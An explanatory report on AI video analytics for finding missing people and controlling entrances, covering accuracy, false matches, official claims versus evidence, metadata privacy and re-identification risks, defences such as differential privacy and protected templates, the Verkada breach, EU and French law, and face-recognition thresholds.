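A video search based on clothing can miss someone who has changed clothes. This is less of a problem for a child who disappeared half an hour ago than for a teenager who has been missing for a week. But even a recently lost child may take off a raincoat, and a school group in identical caps can produce false matches.

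The software can lose more accuracy when it moves to a new site than when a person changes coats. Balasubramanian tested 11 models on nine datasets. CLIP-ReID, the best overall, had an mAP of 66% on the cameras it was trained for, 39% in an underground station, and 14% on a dataset with extreme lighting and partly hidden people. OSNet, a small network, fell from 84% on Market-1501 to 3% on another surveillance dataset. The cameras, lighting and people all differ in these comparisons, so they don't isolate the effect of lighting. They suggest that an operator should test the software on its own cameras, with volunteers, before relying on it.

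### One child among 50,000 visitors

Suppose the festival has 50,000 visitors and the software wrongly matches 0.1% of strangers to the girl. It flags about 50 of them:

$$49{,}999\times0.001\approx50$$

If the system also has a 90% chance of recognising the child, then with 50 false matches the precision is 0.9/(0.9 + 50), or just under 2%. An operator who spends five seconds on each picture can check 50 in about four minutes. That is acceptable for a search, which is rare and urgent, but the same precision would produce too many false alarms in a system that ran continuously.

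The number of false matches grows if the software compares each visitor more than once. With ten independent comparisons per person, it would flag about 1% of the strangers (1 − 0.999¹⁰), or about 500 people. In practice the errors would overlap and fewer people would be flagged, because someone who resembles the girl on one camera will often resemble her on the next.

Restricting the search usually helps more than using a better model. If her father last saw her 15 minutes ago by the main stage, and 2,000 people have passed the nearby cameras since, the software flags about two strangers. A higher threshold also reduces false matches, but it increases the risk of missing the girl. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers, 2024) reports that, in tests on posed photographs of children, cutting the false match rate from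 0.1% to 0.01% lowered the share of correct matches from 95.5% to 82.3%. At the festival, the same change would reduce the number of strangers flagged from 50 to five.

The 0.1% is also an average over all visitors. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, found more false positives among children than among adults in general. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that such differences grow when the gallery and the crowd both contain the affected group, as in a search for a child among other children. If 5,000 of the visitors are children and their false match rate is 1%, the software flags 50 children and 45 adults. The operator then has to tell the girl apart from 50 children who look rather like her.

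### Children's faces change

Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers followed 330 children aged 3 to 18 for up to eight years. The table gives the share of correct matches at a false match rate of 0.1%, by age at the first photograph and time since then:

| Age at first photograph | 0.5–2 years | 2.5–4 years | 4.5–6 years | 6.5–8 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3–5 | 97.8% | 96.3% | 86.7% | 63.1% |
| 5.5–7 | 97.9% | 95.2% | 85.9% | 80.2% |
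| 7.5–9 | 98.3% | 95.7% | 85.7% | 65.6% |
| 9.5–11 | 98.9% | 95.4% | 88.7% | 75.5% |
| 11.5–13 | 99.7% | 95.8% | 89.2% | 72.2% |

The figures in the last column are uncertain because each row includes only 4 to 51 children. Still, growth is clearly a modest problem for the first four years and a large one after six.

Babies and toddlers are much harder to recognise. For *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026) photographed 30 children over two years. With photographs taken up to four months apart and the same false match rate, the best model recognised 30.7% of those first photographed before six months of age and 64.7% of those aged two and a half to three. With photographs taken 20 to 24 months apart, the figures were 14.9% and 51.1%. Retraining raised the last figure to 63.6%, but the researchers had only six children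 left to test it on.

Retraining may help older children more. In *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, Hossain and Schuckers (2026) added 3,500 artificial faces to the training pictures and measured the equal error rate, where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. After three years of growth, the rate was 2.49% without retraining, 1.83% after retraining on real faces alone and 0.98% with the artificial faces added.

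All these studies used photographs taken at close range with good cameras. In Zimbabwe, the children's faces were 22 to 38 pixels across, backlit and in profile. In Jammu, the software missed nearly half the enrolled faces when several people were in view. For a child who went missing this morning, the camera's position probably matters far more than how much the child has grown since the photograph was taken. Growth matters when police have only an old photograph of a child who disappeared years ago.

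### Official successes and measured results

Reports conflict on how well facial recognition has helped Delhi police find missing children. According to Identity Week's *Delhi police used facial recognition to track down 3000 missing children*, a government ministry said that a 2018 trial had checked about 45,000 children and recognised 2,930 as missing within four days. Officers were still working to reunite them with their families. The police told the Delhi High Court the same year that the technology was only 2% accurate, as The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology* reports, and Carnegie Endowment (2020) puts accuracy below 1% in August 2019. None of these reports defines accuracy, and a match is only a lead until somebody confirms the child's identity. The best evidence on outcomes comes from India TV's *Delhi HC expresses disappointment as police fails to trace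 missing children*, which reports that the court later heard the software had not helped to solve any missing-child case.

At the 2025 Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival in the Indian city of Prayagraj, police ran a lost boy's photograph through their software and found him on one of 2,760 cameras, near a tea shop with his grandmother. NDTV's *Tech Savy Maha Kumbh Uses AI Facial Recognition To Reunite Families* (2025) reports that the family was reunited within a couple of hours. According to official totals reported by News Arena India, 54,357 people were reunited with their families, more than 35,000 of them through digital lost-and-found centres. An official told the news agency ANI that there had been no failures, as Deccan Chronicle's *Maha Kumbh* reports.

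Those totals cannot show how well face recognition worked, because the centres also gave lost people food, clothes and somewhere to stay, and many visitors may have walked in and asked for help. Most were not small children: 64% of the first 13,000 or so people reunited were women, according to Akashvani News' *Mahakumbh* (2025).

The South Korean city of Anyang developed its search system after a research project on identifying missing children, but the best-known people it has found are adults. *In a first in South Korea, AI locates missing person* (Shin, 2025) describes how police entered a man's photograph and a description of his grey T-shirt and black trousers, limited the search to his neighbourhood and found him within three hours. They estimated that a manual search could have taken more than ten hours.

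In October 2025, an 88-year-old man with dementia left home in Anyang. The only recent picture came from a lift camera and showed him from behind, with a white hat and a cane. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Gets the Job Done* reports that the software searched footage from more than 2,000 cameras in one second, and police had his last known movements by 7:05 am. They still had to search on foot, and found him in a basement machine room at 10:04. The case is a good example of searching by body and clothing, since a face search would have been useless with that picture.

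Seoul is connecting about 123,000 cameras for the same purpose. SmartCitiesWorld's *Seoul uses AI to speed up missing persons search* reports that the system has been used in about 1,600 cases so far. That figure includes other investigations and doesn't show how many people were found. Like Anyang's, the system works through city control centres rather than at the edge.

Companies make similar claims. The Russian firm NtechLab says its system helped find 250 missing children in the Novosibirsk region in under 18 months, with more than 99.9% accuracy (Mulko, 2026, *Российский ИИ помог найти 250 пропавших детей в Новосибирской области*). If that accuracy refers to false matches, the system could still wrongly flag up to 50 people among 50,000 visitors. *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location of 34* (2026) is a press release from Clearview AI, which sells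 face search to police.

Nobody appears to have independently evaluated any of these programmes. Some of the rescues are surely real, but nobody has published how many searches failed, how many strangers staff approached by mistake, or how many of the children would have turned up just as quickly without video analytics.

### The means to find anyone

The argument for these systems is that a lost child can come to serious harm within minutes. The search begins at a parent's request and can end when the child is safe. It may also be less intrusive than having staff watch hours of footage of everyone who was there.

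Critics object that a system able to find one child can find anyone. Searching 2,000 cameras in one second is plausible only if the software computes a description of everyone who passes them, before anyone is missing. With a different photograph, the same search can find a protester or a woman who has left a violent husband. The husband could also report her missing, so even a search for a missing person can harm the person it finds. Some laws make an exception for missing people, but it restricts who may search without removing the system's ability to find anyone.

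The Delhi High Court directed the police to use face recognition to find missing children, but its use spread to peaceful protests without legal oversight, according to the Carnegie Endowment. OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reports that police identified more than 2,500 people with criminal records at a protest site in July 2026. A later entry in the same incident database, *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026), reports that at least 25 people whom the system had placed at the protests were in jail at the time. Seoul plans to extend its own network to criminal investigations once the network is complete.

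An operator could leave stored video unanalysed until a parent reports a child missing, then delete the embeddings after the search. This would avoid a permanent searchable record of everyone's movements and delay the search by only a few minutes. Seoul's software can reportedly process 100 hours of footage in ten minutes, so half an hour of video from 50 cameras near where the child went missing would take two and a half minutes. Someone would still have to control who may start a search.

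At the Kumbh Mela, the telecom company Vi gave some families free bead bracelets engraved with a relative's phone number, as Ogilvy's *Vi Number Rakshak* describes. This simpler method needs no camera and works for children too young to remember a number, the age group for which age estimation and face recognition perform worst.

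## What the metadata still reveals about people

A search for a lost child can succeed only if the stored metadata distinguishes one person from another. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that an edge system protects privacy because it sends metadata instead of video. Researchers have made similar claims for years. *Interactive Surveillance Technologies for Dense Crowds* (2018) argues that software using only pedestrians' trajectories poses "no threat to privacy and anonymity". *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (2025) states that using only the positions of people's joints "satisfies privacy concerns", although the method is designed to recognise people after they change clothes.

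The claim is too broad to be simply true or false, because "metadata" covers everything from a head count to a face embedding:

| Record | What it can reveal | What else someone needs |
|---|---|---|
| Count of people | How busy a place is | A staff rota, if the count is one |
| Boxes without track numbers | Where people stood and roughly how tall they were | Enough frames to join the boxes into a route |
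| Tracks with times | Routes, waits and meetings | Ticket or door records, or a sighting of the person |
| Clothing and body attributes | Who fits a description | A witness, or a picture from the same day |
| Joint positions over time | A person's build and way of walking | Earlier recordings of that person |
| Face embedding | Identity, and a likeness of the face | A named photograph and compatible software |

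A count of people reveals almost nothing about anyone in a busy hall, but in a staff corridor at 3 am, a count of one identifies the night guard to anyone who has the rota. Similarly, bounding boxes without track numbers are anonymous in a crowd, but in an otherwise empty corridor they must all belong to the same person, so anyone can link them to rebuild that person's route.

The operator can learn much more from tracks than an outsider can. Suppose track 31, the owner of the suitcase, passes ticket gate 4 at 08:41:07, and the ticketing system shows that a named customer's card opened the gate in the same second. Matching the two records gives the track a name without any face recognition. A thief who steals only the tracks cannot make this match, though somebody who saw the traveller at the gate could find the right track and follow it. The French law on the Olympic trials prohibited automated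 links between the video software and other personal data, according to *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024), a legal summary by CNIL, the French data protection authority.

### How few sightings single somebody out

The best evidence on movement records comes from mobile phones. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) used three months of call records from a million people. Each record gave a user number, the hour and the nearest antenna, which placed the phone within about a square kilometre. The researchers picked a few random points from one person's records and checked whether anyone else's records contained the same points. Two points singled out 69% of people, three points 93% and four points 98%. For a population of 60 million, they estimated that four points would still single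 out 93%, with a lower bound of 22%.

*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) found an even sharper rise among 100,000 people in Japan. Knowing one place and time for a person was enough to single out about 13% of them, and knowing two was enough for about 97%.

Even after a record had been singled out, naming its owner used to take a skilled investigator a lot of work. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave that work to AI agents. The researchers recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone positions around each person's real home and, where applicable, workplace. The agents worked out these addresses, then searched public registers, company websites and social media. They returned 19 names, of which 18 were right. On average, each person took 17 minutes and cost $2.24. The researchers' own searches had suggested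 that only 25 of the 43 could be named, since people in large apartment blocks or with little online presence are harder to identify. In a comparable 2007 study, Krumm used a telephone directory and named about 5% of 172 drivers.

These figures do not transfer directly to station cameras. A phone record follows one person for months under one number, while a camera's track number lasts only until the person leaves the view. Someone who stole a day of unlinked tracks from one hall would have many short walks and no easy way to tell which belonged to the same person. The phone results start to apply once the system links tracks across cameras and days, as a re-identification search does. A commuter's linked record would show the same entrance at 8:40 and the same platform at 17:50 every weekday, and street cameras might also show the commuter's front door.

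Leaving out the number that links a person's records does not always prevent re-identification. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) describes software that grouped trips from Berlin and Beijing by person without any user identifiers, using only assumptions about people's daily habits. Four random points were then enough to re-identify a significant share of individuals' trips.

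### A body or a face as a list of numbers

Software can identify people from their joint positions alone, even though these show each person only as a stick figure. *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 people, using the three-dimensional positions of their joints. The software had learned from labelled recordings of the same people, taken from other camera angles. It named the right person in 75.4% of the test clips, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

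The researchers then altered the joint positions to hide who was moving. A recogniser trained on the original data now named the right person only 10.4% of the time. When they retrained it on altered data, its accuracy rose to 43.4%, and their strongest recogniser reached 49.3%. Privacy tests can therefore be badly misleading if they use only recognisers that haven't been trained on altered data. The alteration also made the data less useful, as the accuracy of software that recognises actions fell from 89.1% to 83.9% with retraining and to 37% without it.

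The software would make far more mistakes among 10,000 travellers than among forty people. But a large station could plausibly have forty staff, and the cameras film them every day.

*StablePrivacy* (2026) tests a stronger disguise that replaces each person in a video with an artificial one in the same pose. On a standard set of surveillance videos, one gait recogniser's top match was correct 24.7% of the time with the original people and 13.0% with the artificial ones. The artificial people still walk like the originals, despite their different faces, bodies and clothes, because the disguise has to preserve the movements that make the video useful.

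Face embeddings are the most revealing of these records, because anyone with a named photograph and the same recognition software can search them. A thief may also be able to produce a good likeness of the original face from an embedding. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, generated realistic portraits from embeddings and submitted them to four other face recognition systems. Those systems accepted an average of 68% to 84% of the portraits as the right person, depending on which software had produced the embedding. Four of the six products tested disguise the face before computing its embedding to protect privacy, but this gave no clear protection against the attack.

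The acceptance threshold was lenient, since it would also have let through one stranger in a hundred, and the original pictures were high-quality portraits. With smaller pictures, 112 pixels square, the average was 63%. The faces of 22 to 38 pixels that cameras captured in Zimbabwe would probably give poorer likenesses. Even so, the technique seems to have improved a lot since 2022, when Wenger, Falzon and colleagues found in *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* that people and commercial software could re-identify reconstructed faces at up to four times the rate of a random baseline. They concluded that embeddings should count as personally identifiable information. According to *DiffMI* (2025), organisations frequently store embeddings unencrypted because they consider them "non-sensitive", even though people cannot replace their faces as they would a stolen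 password.

### Searchable text about everyone

Across a whole city, metadata can reveal more about people than the video it describes, because nobody has time to watch all the video, even though the video reveals more about one person on one day. Five hundred cameras record 12,000 hours a day, which would take 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts to watch once. CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from the French human rights commission, observes that cameras already produce far more images than people can view or analyse, and that supporters of automated analysis want it to fill this gap.

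The shortage of people to watch surveillance footage has unintentionally protected privacy. An operator who has only recordings needs a good enough reason to spend hours finding out where a woman in a green coat went last Tuesday. With a database of clothing, places and times, the search takes seconds, and the operator can repeat it for everyone who met her.

Metadata can also be kept longer than video. At the rates calculated earlier, a disk that holds 30 days of video from one camera could hold about 1,500 days, or just over four years, of descriptions of the same scenes. The London station trial kept its alert data far longer than its images.

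Metadata has advantages over video. A bored guard cannot use a list of coordinates to stare at people, and a database can log every search, whereas nobody records what a guard looks at on a wall of screens. The benefit is greatest when the equipment sends only the events it is configured to detect. A message that a bag has stood alone in hall 2 for two minutes contains no information about the thousands of people who walked past it. The claim that metadata protects privacy is fairly strong for that design, but weak for one that continuously describes everyone in case somebody needs to search later.

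### Blurring, deleting and rounding

The most direct defence is to blur people before the video leaves the camera or edge device. This depends on detecting every person in every frame. *Privid* (2021) reports that a good detector missed 29% of the people and vehicles in a campus video and 76% in a video of a city street. A single missed frame can reveal a face. Even when a face is blurred, a distinctive bag or bicycle can identify the person, and a blacked-out silhouette still shows how someone walks. Blurring also makes it harder for an operator to find the owner of a suitcase, and changing a setting can reverse it, as happened with suspected fare evaders in London.

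Dropping fields is cheaper and more reliable, because nobody can steal or misuse data that the device never sent. The suitcase rule needs an object class, a position and a time, but not the colour of anyone's coat, an estimated age or an embedding. To find the owner later, however, staff will have to go back to the video, which may no longer exist.

Rounding times and places protects people less than might be expected. The phone records in which 98% of people could be singled out were already rounded to the hour and to about a square kilometre. Farzanehfar and colleagues cite earlier research in which making the data even coarser reduced the risk only slowly. Rounding would also ruin a live alert, since staff cannot find a bag if they know only the station and the hour. It suits an archive for planning, preferably one that holds totals instead of individual tracks.

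Short retention periods limit how many records anyone can link. If a station deletes all embeddings after two hours, an intruder cannot connect this morning's commuter with yesterday's, and neither can investigators who arrive the next day. Retention limits do not prevent misuse in the first two hours. They still seem to offer better protection relative to their drawbacks than most technical methods of disguising the data, provided that the deletion covers backups and copies on the central server.

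### Answers about crowds instead of people

An operator can answer many useful questions about crowds, such as how many people use an entrance each hour, without releasing individual records. However, exact answers can still expose an individual. If one query counts everyone in a hall and another counts everyone except people in green coats, the difference may be one traveller. Differential privacy prevents this by adding enough random noise to each answer to hide whether any one person was there.

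*Privid* applies the idea to video by limiting how long a person is visible instead of trying to find everyone in the picture. The owner of the cameras chooses a policy that covers anyone who appears at most *K* times for at most *ρ* seconds each time. Let *v* be the real video and *v′* an imaginary one that is identical except that one such person never appears. For every set of possible answers *S*, the system *M* must satisfy

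$$\Pr[M(v)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(v')\in S]$$

The inequality must also hold with *v* and *v′* exchanged. With ε = 1, no answer can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the person present as without. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

To work out the noise, the system cuts the video into pieces of *c* seconds and analyses each piece separately. If each piece may add at most *m* rows to a table, one person can change at most

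$$\Delta = m\,K\left(1+\left\lceil \frac{\rho}{c}\right\rceil\right)$$

rows, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The system then adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has an average size of Δ/ε.

Suppose a station counts the people who enter a hall. It uses five-second pieces with at most ten new arrivals in each, and protects anyone who passes twice a day for up to a minute each time. Then Δ is 10 × 2 × 13, or 260, and with ε = 1 the count will be wrong by 260 people on average. That is 13% of an hourly total of 2,000, but less than 1% of a daily total of 30,000. The protection therefore makes answers about the last five minutes much less accurate, but has little effect on answers about long periods.

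*Privid*'s own tests gave answers that were 79% to 99% accurate compared with the same analysis without protection. The lowest figure was for counting people who walked across a campus in one direction over 12 hours. An imperfect detector can still be used to set the policy, because it only has to estimate the longest time anyone stays in view. On the city street, it estimated 354 seconds when the true figure was 270, so the error was on the safe side.

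People who stay in view longer than the policy covers get weaker protection. In a station, these may be homeless people. An operator can cover benches and other waiting areas with a fixed mask, which reduced the longest visible stay by a factor of 1.7 to 9.7 in the tests. Each query uses up part of a privacy budget, and once the budget for a stretch of video is gone, the system must refuse further queries about it.

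Differential privacy cannot work for the main tasks of a security system. An alert has to report where one particular bag or person is, and noise that hid this would make the alert useless. *Privid* excludes searches for missing children from its scope for the same reason. Differentially private statistics could replace a store of individual tracks kept for planning, which would leave fewer records to search or steal.

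### Encrypted and altered templates

Ordinary encryption protects embeddings on a stolen disk or an intercepted connection. But the software normally has to decrypt them to compare them, so an intruder who controls the running server can read them too. Homomorphic encryption removes this weakness by letting a computer compare embeddings without decrypting them. *Pura* (2025) describes a face recognition system that uses it. Han and colleagues say such methods require a lot of computation, which matters more on a camera's chip than in a data centre.

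A protected template takes fewer resources. The software scrambles the embedding with a secret setting and stores only the result. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 24745, nobody should be able to recover the face, link templates from two different systems, or keep using a template after its owner has replaced it, much as an old password stops working once it is changed.

Actual schemes fall short of this. Han and colleagues repeated their reconstruction test on templates from three protection methods. Two of them cut acceptance of the generated portraits to less than 16% on three of the four recognition systems. On the fourth, a lightweight model suited to small devices, acceptance remained at 50% for one method and 79% for the other. With the third method, acceptance ranged from 55% to 82%, but the researchers used the same random setting for every person in that test, which probably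 made the method easier to defeat.

Protecting face data can also make recognition less accurate. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) reduces each face to 64 or 128 bits, which the user carries on a card, so there is no central database to steal. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the 64-bit version recognised the right person 71% of the time and the 128-bit version 66%. The test covered only 55 people, so the difference between the versions may be due to chance, but both rejected roughly three in ten legitimate users, which is too many for a staff door.

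Encryption does not stop an authorised operator from running an improper search. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes an independent recorder that Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, proposes for this problem. Before any result leaves the camera network, the operator must declare the source cameras, the period and the purpose. Without seeing the content of the result, the recorder checks the declaration against the rules and stores it in a log that nobody can alter undetected. An operator could still claim to be looking for a missing child and search for somebody else. Only an unannounced audit that compared the declaration with the released data would expose the lie, so the scheme depends on how often audits happen and how severe the penalties are.

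### One hacked camera or the whole archive

Edge devices are hard to secure because there are so many of them, strangers can reach them, and the operator has to keep the software on every one up to date. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of breaking into any given device each year. If break-ins are independent, an operator with 500 devices has a more than 99% chance of at least one a year (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) and should expect about five. A central server with the same 1% risk will probably go the year without a break-in, but a break-in there would expose all 500 sites, so the expected number of exposed sites is also five.

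The edge design replaces the risk of a rare, disastrous breach with frequent small ones, which is often preferable. This works only if the devices are independent. Five hundred identical cameras with the same flaw or password can all be breached together, and so can cameras managed from a single account, which most operators want.

A breach at the American company Verkada in March 2021 shows what an administrator account can expose. Verkada sold cameras that customers managed through a central web platform, with archived footage stored in Amazon's cloud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), an intruder used a flaw in a customer support server to take over an account with full administrative rights. It gave access to more than 150,000 live cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals,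 women's health clinics and prison cells. Before a journalist's call alerted Verkada to the breach, the intruder looked through thousands of these cameras and copied several gigabytes of data, including video archives, floor plans and customers' Wi-Fi credentials.

The intruder ran searches with Verkada's "People Analytics" feature, which lets users filter pictures of people by gender or clothing colour and search them by face. The intruder also executed commands on customers' cameras. Placing a computer at each site gives little protection if a central account can control all of those computers.

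Verkada said the intruder had accessed the cameras of only 97 of its 6,000 customers, SecurityWeek reports. That is compatible with the complaint, because one customer may have hundreds of cameras. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company agreed to pay $2.95 million and improve its security in a settlement that also covered its marketing emails.

The complaint also describes an earlier breach. In December 2020, an intruder installed Mirai, malware best known for infecting internet-connected cameras and routers, on a Verkada server and used it to attack other internet addresses. Verkada did not notice for more than two weeks, until Amazon's security staff flagged the activity. Verkada's logs were so poor that investigators could not tell whether the intruder had taken any data.

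A central archive of metadata may be an even better target than a video archive, because it is small. A month of video from 500 cameras at 4 Mbit/s fills about 650 terabytes, too much to copy quickly or unnoticed. If 100,000 people a day each pass ten cameras, and each camera computes a 2,000-byte face embedding for every person, a month of embeddings takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

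### When the law treats metadata as personal

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the people in it, given current technology and how it may develop. This test comes from Recital 26, which helps to interpret the law. European data protection authorities have broken it down into whether someone can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. Linked tracks clearly fail the first two parts, even without names. Thees and colleagues argue that being able to identify a person in minutes for a few dollars strengthens the case that identification is "reasonably likely".

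CNIL holds that "augmented" cameras, which use software to analyse images, generally process personal data. The analysis itself counts as processing, so an operator cannot avoid the law by sending only metadata or deleting the images at once. CNIL recommends deleting source images almost immediately, or producing anonymous data, to reduce the risk. In a later statement on its inspections, CNIL (2024) includes cameras whose software counts people or reports abandoned luggage in this category.

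Under lighter rules for statistics, an operator may be able to film people without giving them a right to object. The output must be aggregated and anonymous, and the system must not trigger an immediate decision. CNIL's example is a metro operator that measures crowding to show passengers which trains have the most room. A crowd-density alert that sends staff to a platform does not qualify, even if it contains the same number, because its purpose is operational. In France, police uses in public places, such as detecting offences, need a specific law. CNIL says that without one, a town may not even run software on its street cameras to detect illegal dumping.

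Biometric data falls under stricter rules. Data is legally biometric if it concerns physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and its purpose is to identify or authenticate a particular person. A face embedding computed for a search meets both conditions. Joint positions used to detect a fall meet only the first, so they are personal but not biometric. If the operator later uses the same stored positions to recognise the person by their walk, they become biometric data.

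## Recognising a face at a controlled entrance

A locked staff door is the easiest place to use face recognition. Staff want the software to recognise them, so they stand still and look at the camera, and the operator can choose the lighting. But nobody checks a picture before the lock opens, so a false match lets a stranger in. This is more serious than a false alert about a suitcase, which takes up half a minute of an operator's time.

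### From enrolment to the open door

Suppose a technician needs access to a station's server room. A colleague checks her identity documents and photographs her. The software rejects the photograph if it is blurred or badly lit, or if her eyes are closed, since a poor photograph would make every later comparison less reliable. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRVT Quality Assessment report seeks to improve face biometrics performance* calls the quality of these reference photographs critical. The software then computes an embedding of her face and stores it as her template, together with a list of the doors she may use.

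When she arrives at the server room, the equipment goes through these steps:

1. The camera takes a picture, and a detector finds the face in it. If there are several faces, the software has to choose one, usually the largest.
2. An alignment program finds the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates and scales the picture so that they fall in standard positions.
3. A quality check discards unusable pictures and has the camera take another.
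4. A liveness check looks for signs that the camera is seeing a photograph, a screen or a mask.
5. A neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding.
6. The software compares this embedding with one stored template, or with all of them, and computes a similarity score for each comparison.
7. If a score reaches the threshold, the access system checks whether that person may use this door at this hour, and releases the lock.
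8. If no score is high enough, the technician tries again. After a few failures she uses a fallback, such as a card with a PIN or a call to reception.

The test system in Jammu compares face embeddings by cosine similarity, the same measure used to search for a lost child. Singh and colleagues say the threshold is usually between 0.6 and 0.8. A cosine of 0.6 means that the two embeddings point about 53° apart, and 0.8 means about 37°.

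A similarity score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the match is 70% certain. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading any similarity score as a probability, and notes that developers use different scales, which can change between versions of one product. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the scientist who presents NIST's face tests, describes two recent programs that compared the same two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. One returned a score of 6,803.72 and the other 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match. An operator who updates the software therefore has to set the threshold again.

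The system's owner chooses the threshold as a matter of policy. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between images of different people that the software accepts. It also raises the false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of comparisons between images of the same person that the software rejects.

### How the network learns to separate faces

The network's developers train it on many pictures of people other than the technician, so that it places pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. Enrolling the technician, or anyone else new, then requires only a photograph and no further training.

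The Jammu system uses a network trained with ArcFace, a method that Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, introduced. During training, each person in the dataset has a centre, which is a direction that the network learns along with everything else. For every picture, the training program measures the angle between the picture's embedding and each centre. It then adjusts the network to reduce a loss. For a single picture, the formula in *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) is equivalent to

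$$\text{loss}=\ln\Bigl(1+\sum_{j}e^{\,s\,[\cos\theta_j-\cos(\theta+m)]}\Bigr)$$

Here *θ* is the angle between the picture and the centre of the person it shows, *θⱼ* is the angle between the picture and the centre of another person *j*, and the sum covers all the other people. The program averages this loss over all the pictures. The scale *s* determines how sharply the loss reacts to differences between the angles. The margin *m* makes the task harder, because the program treats each picture as if it were further from its own centre than it is.

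Suppose a picture lies 40° from its own centre and 60° from the only other centre. Without a margin, the loss is almost zero (for *s* = 64) because the picture is already closer to the right person, so the network learns little from it. With a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, the program treats the 40° as 69°. The picture then counts as closer to the wrong person, and the loss rises to about 8.7. The loss stays substantial until the network has moved the picture to within about 31° of its own centre.

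The result is tight clusters with empty space between them. That space matters because the people who use the door were almost certainly not in the training data, so their clusters will be less tidy.

### One claimed identity or a gallery of 2,000

At a door with a card reader, the system performs verification (1:1), comparing the person's face with the one enrolled for that card. At a door without a card reader, it performs identification (1:N), comparing the face with every enrolled face. Identification is more convenient, but the larger number of comparisons makes it more likely that a stranger will be falsely matched.

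Let *N* be the number of people in the gallery. The software correctly rejects a stranger in one comparison with probability 1 − FMR. It keeps the door shut only if it rejects the stranger in all *N* comparisons, which has a probability of (1 − FMR)ᴺ if the comparisons are independent. The probability that it opens the door is therefore

$$P(\text{stranger accepted}) = 1-(1-\text{FMR})^N \approx N\times\text{FMR}$$

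NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* derives the same formula and notes that the approximation on the right holds when the FMR is much smaller than 1/*N*. With an FMR of one in a million, the results are:

| People in the gallery | Chance of accepting a stranger, per attempt | One acceptance in |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (card states the identity) | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 attempts |
| 50 | 0.005% | 20,000 |
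| 500 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 20,000 | 2.0% | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.6 |

If 20 strangers a day tried a door with 2,000 enrolled staff, the software would admit one about every 25 days. At the card door, a stranger would first need somebody's card and would then have a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted as its owner. To get the chance that low with a gallery of 2,000, the operator would need a false match rate (FMR) of one in two billion. Few operators could run enough comparisons to check that rate, and the higher threshold would lock out more staff.

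#### Where the independence assumption fails

All 2,000 comparisons use the same picture of the same stranger, so they are not independent. An employee's brother is far more likely than average to get in, and most other people are less likely. The average in the table is still not too low, because the chance of at least one false match can't exceed *N* × FMR, however closely the comparisons are related. But the average can hide a large risk from a few people. In an extreme case, one stranger in a hundred could have a 20% chance of getting in while the other 99 had none.

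The limit also holds only if the FMR is accurate for the people and pictures at that door. NIST notes that developers often calibrate thresholds in their own trials, with a different mix of people, and that error rates differ between groups. It recommends running external tests before installation, and then bulk searches on the operator's own system.

The formula assumes *N* separate comparisons, but according to NIST a significant minority of search programs don't work that way. Some of these adjust their scores to the gallery so that the false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. For those programs, the table is too pessimistic at large sites. The operator therefore has to test the search function itself rather than rely on a figure for single comparisons.

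### NIST's latest results

NIST runs ongoing tests of both tasks on photographs that developers never see. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a developer's summary of results as of 19 October 2026, lists six verification scenarios, using visa photographs, police mugshots, and pictures from border crossings and kiosks.

In the March 2026 update, the company Iris ID's first entry had an FNMR of 1.08% at an FMR of one in a million when comparing one border photograph with another (Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*). It ranked 112th among more than 350 programs, so its error rate is a reasonable guide to what a decent but unexceptional product can do. The best programs already had an FNMR of 0.25% to 0.35% at the same FMR in August 2020, though on carefully controlled visa photographs (Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs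 lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*).

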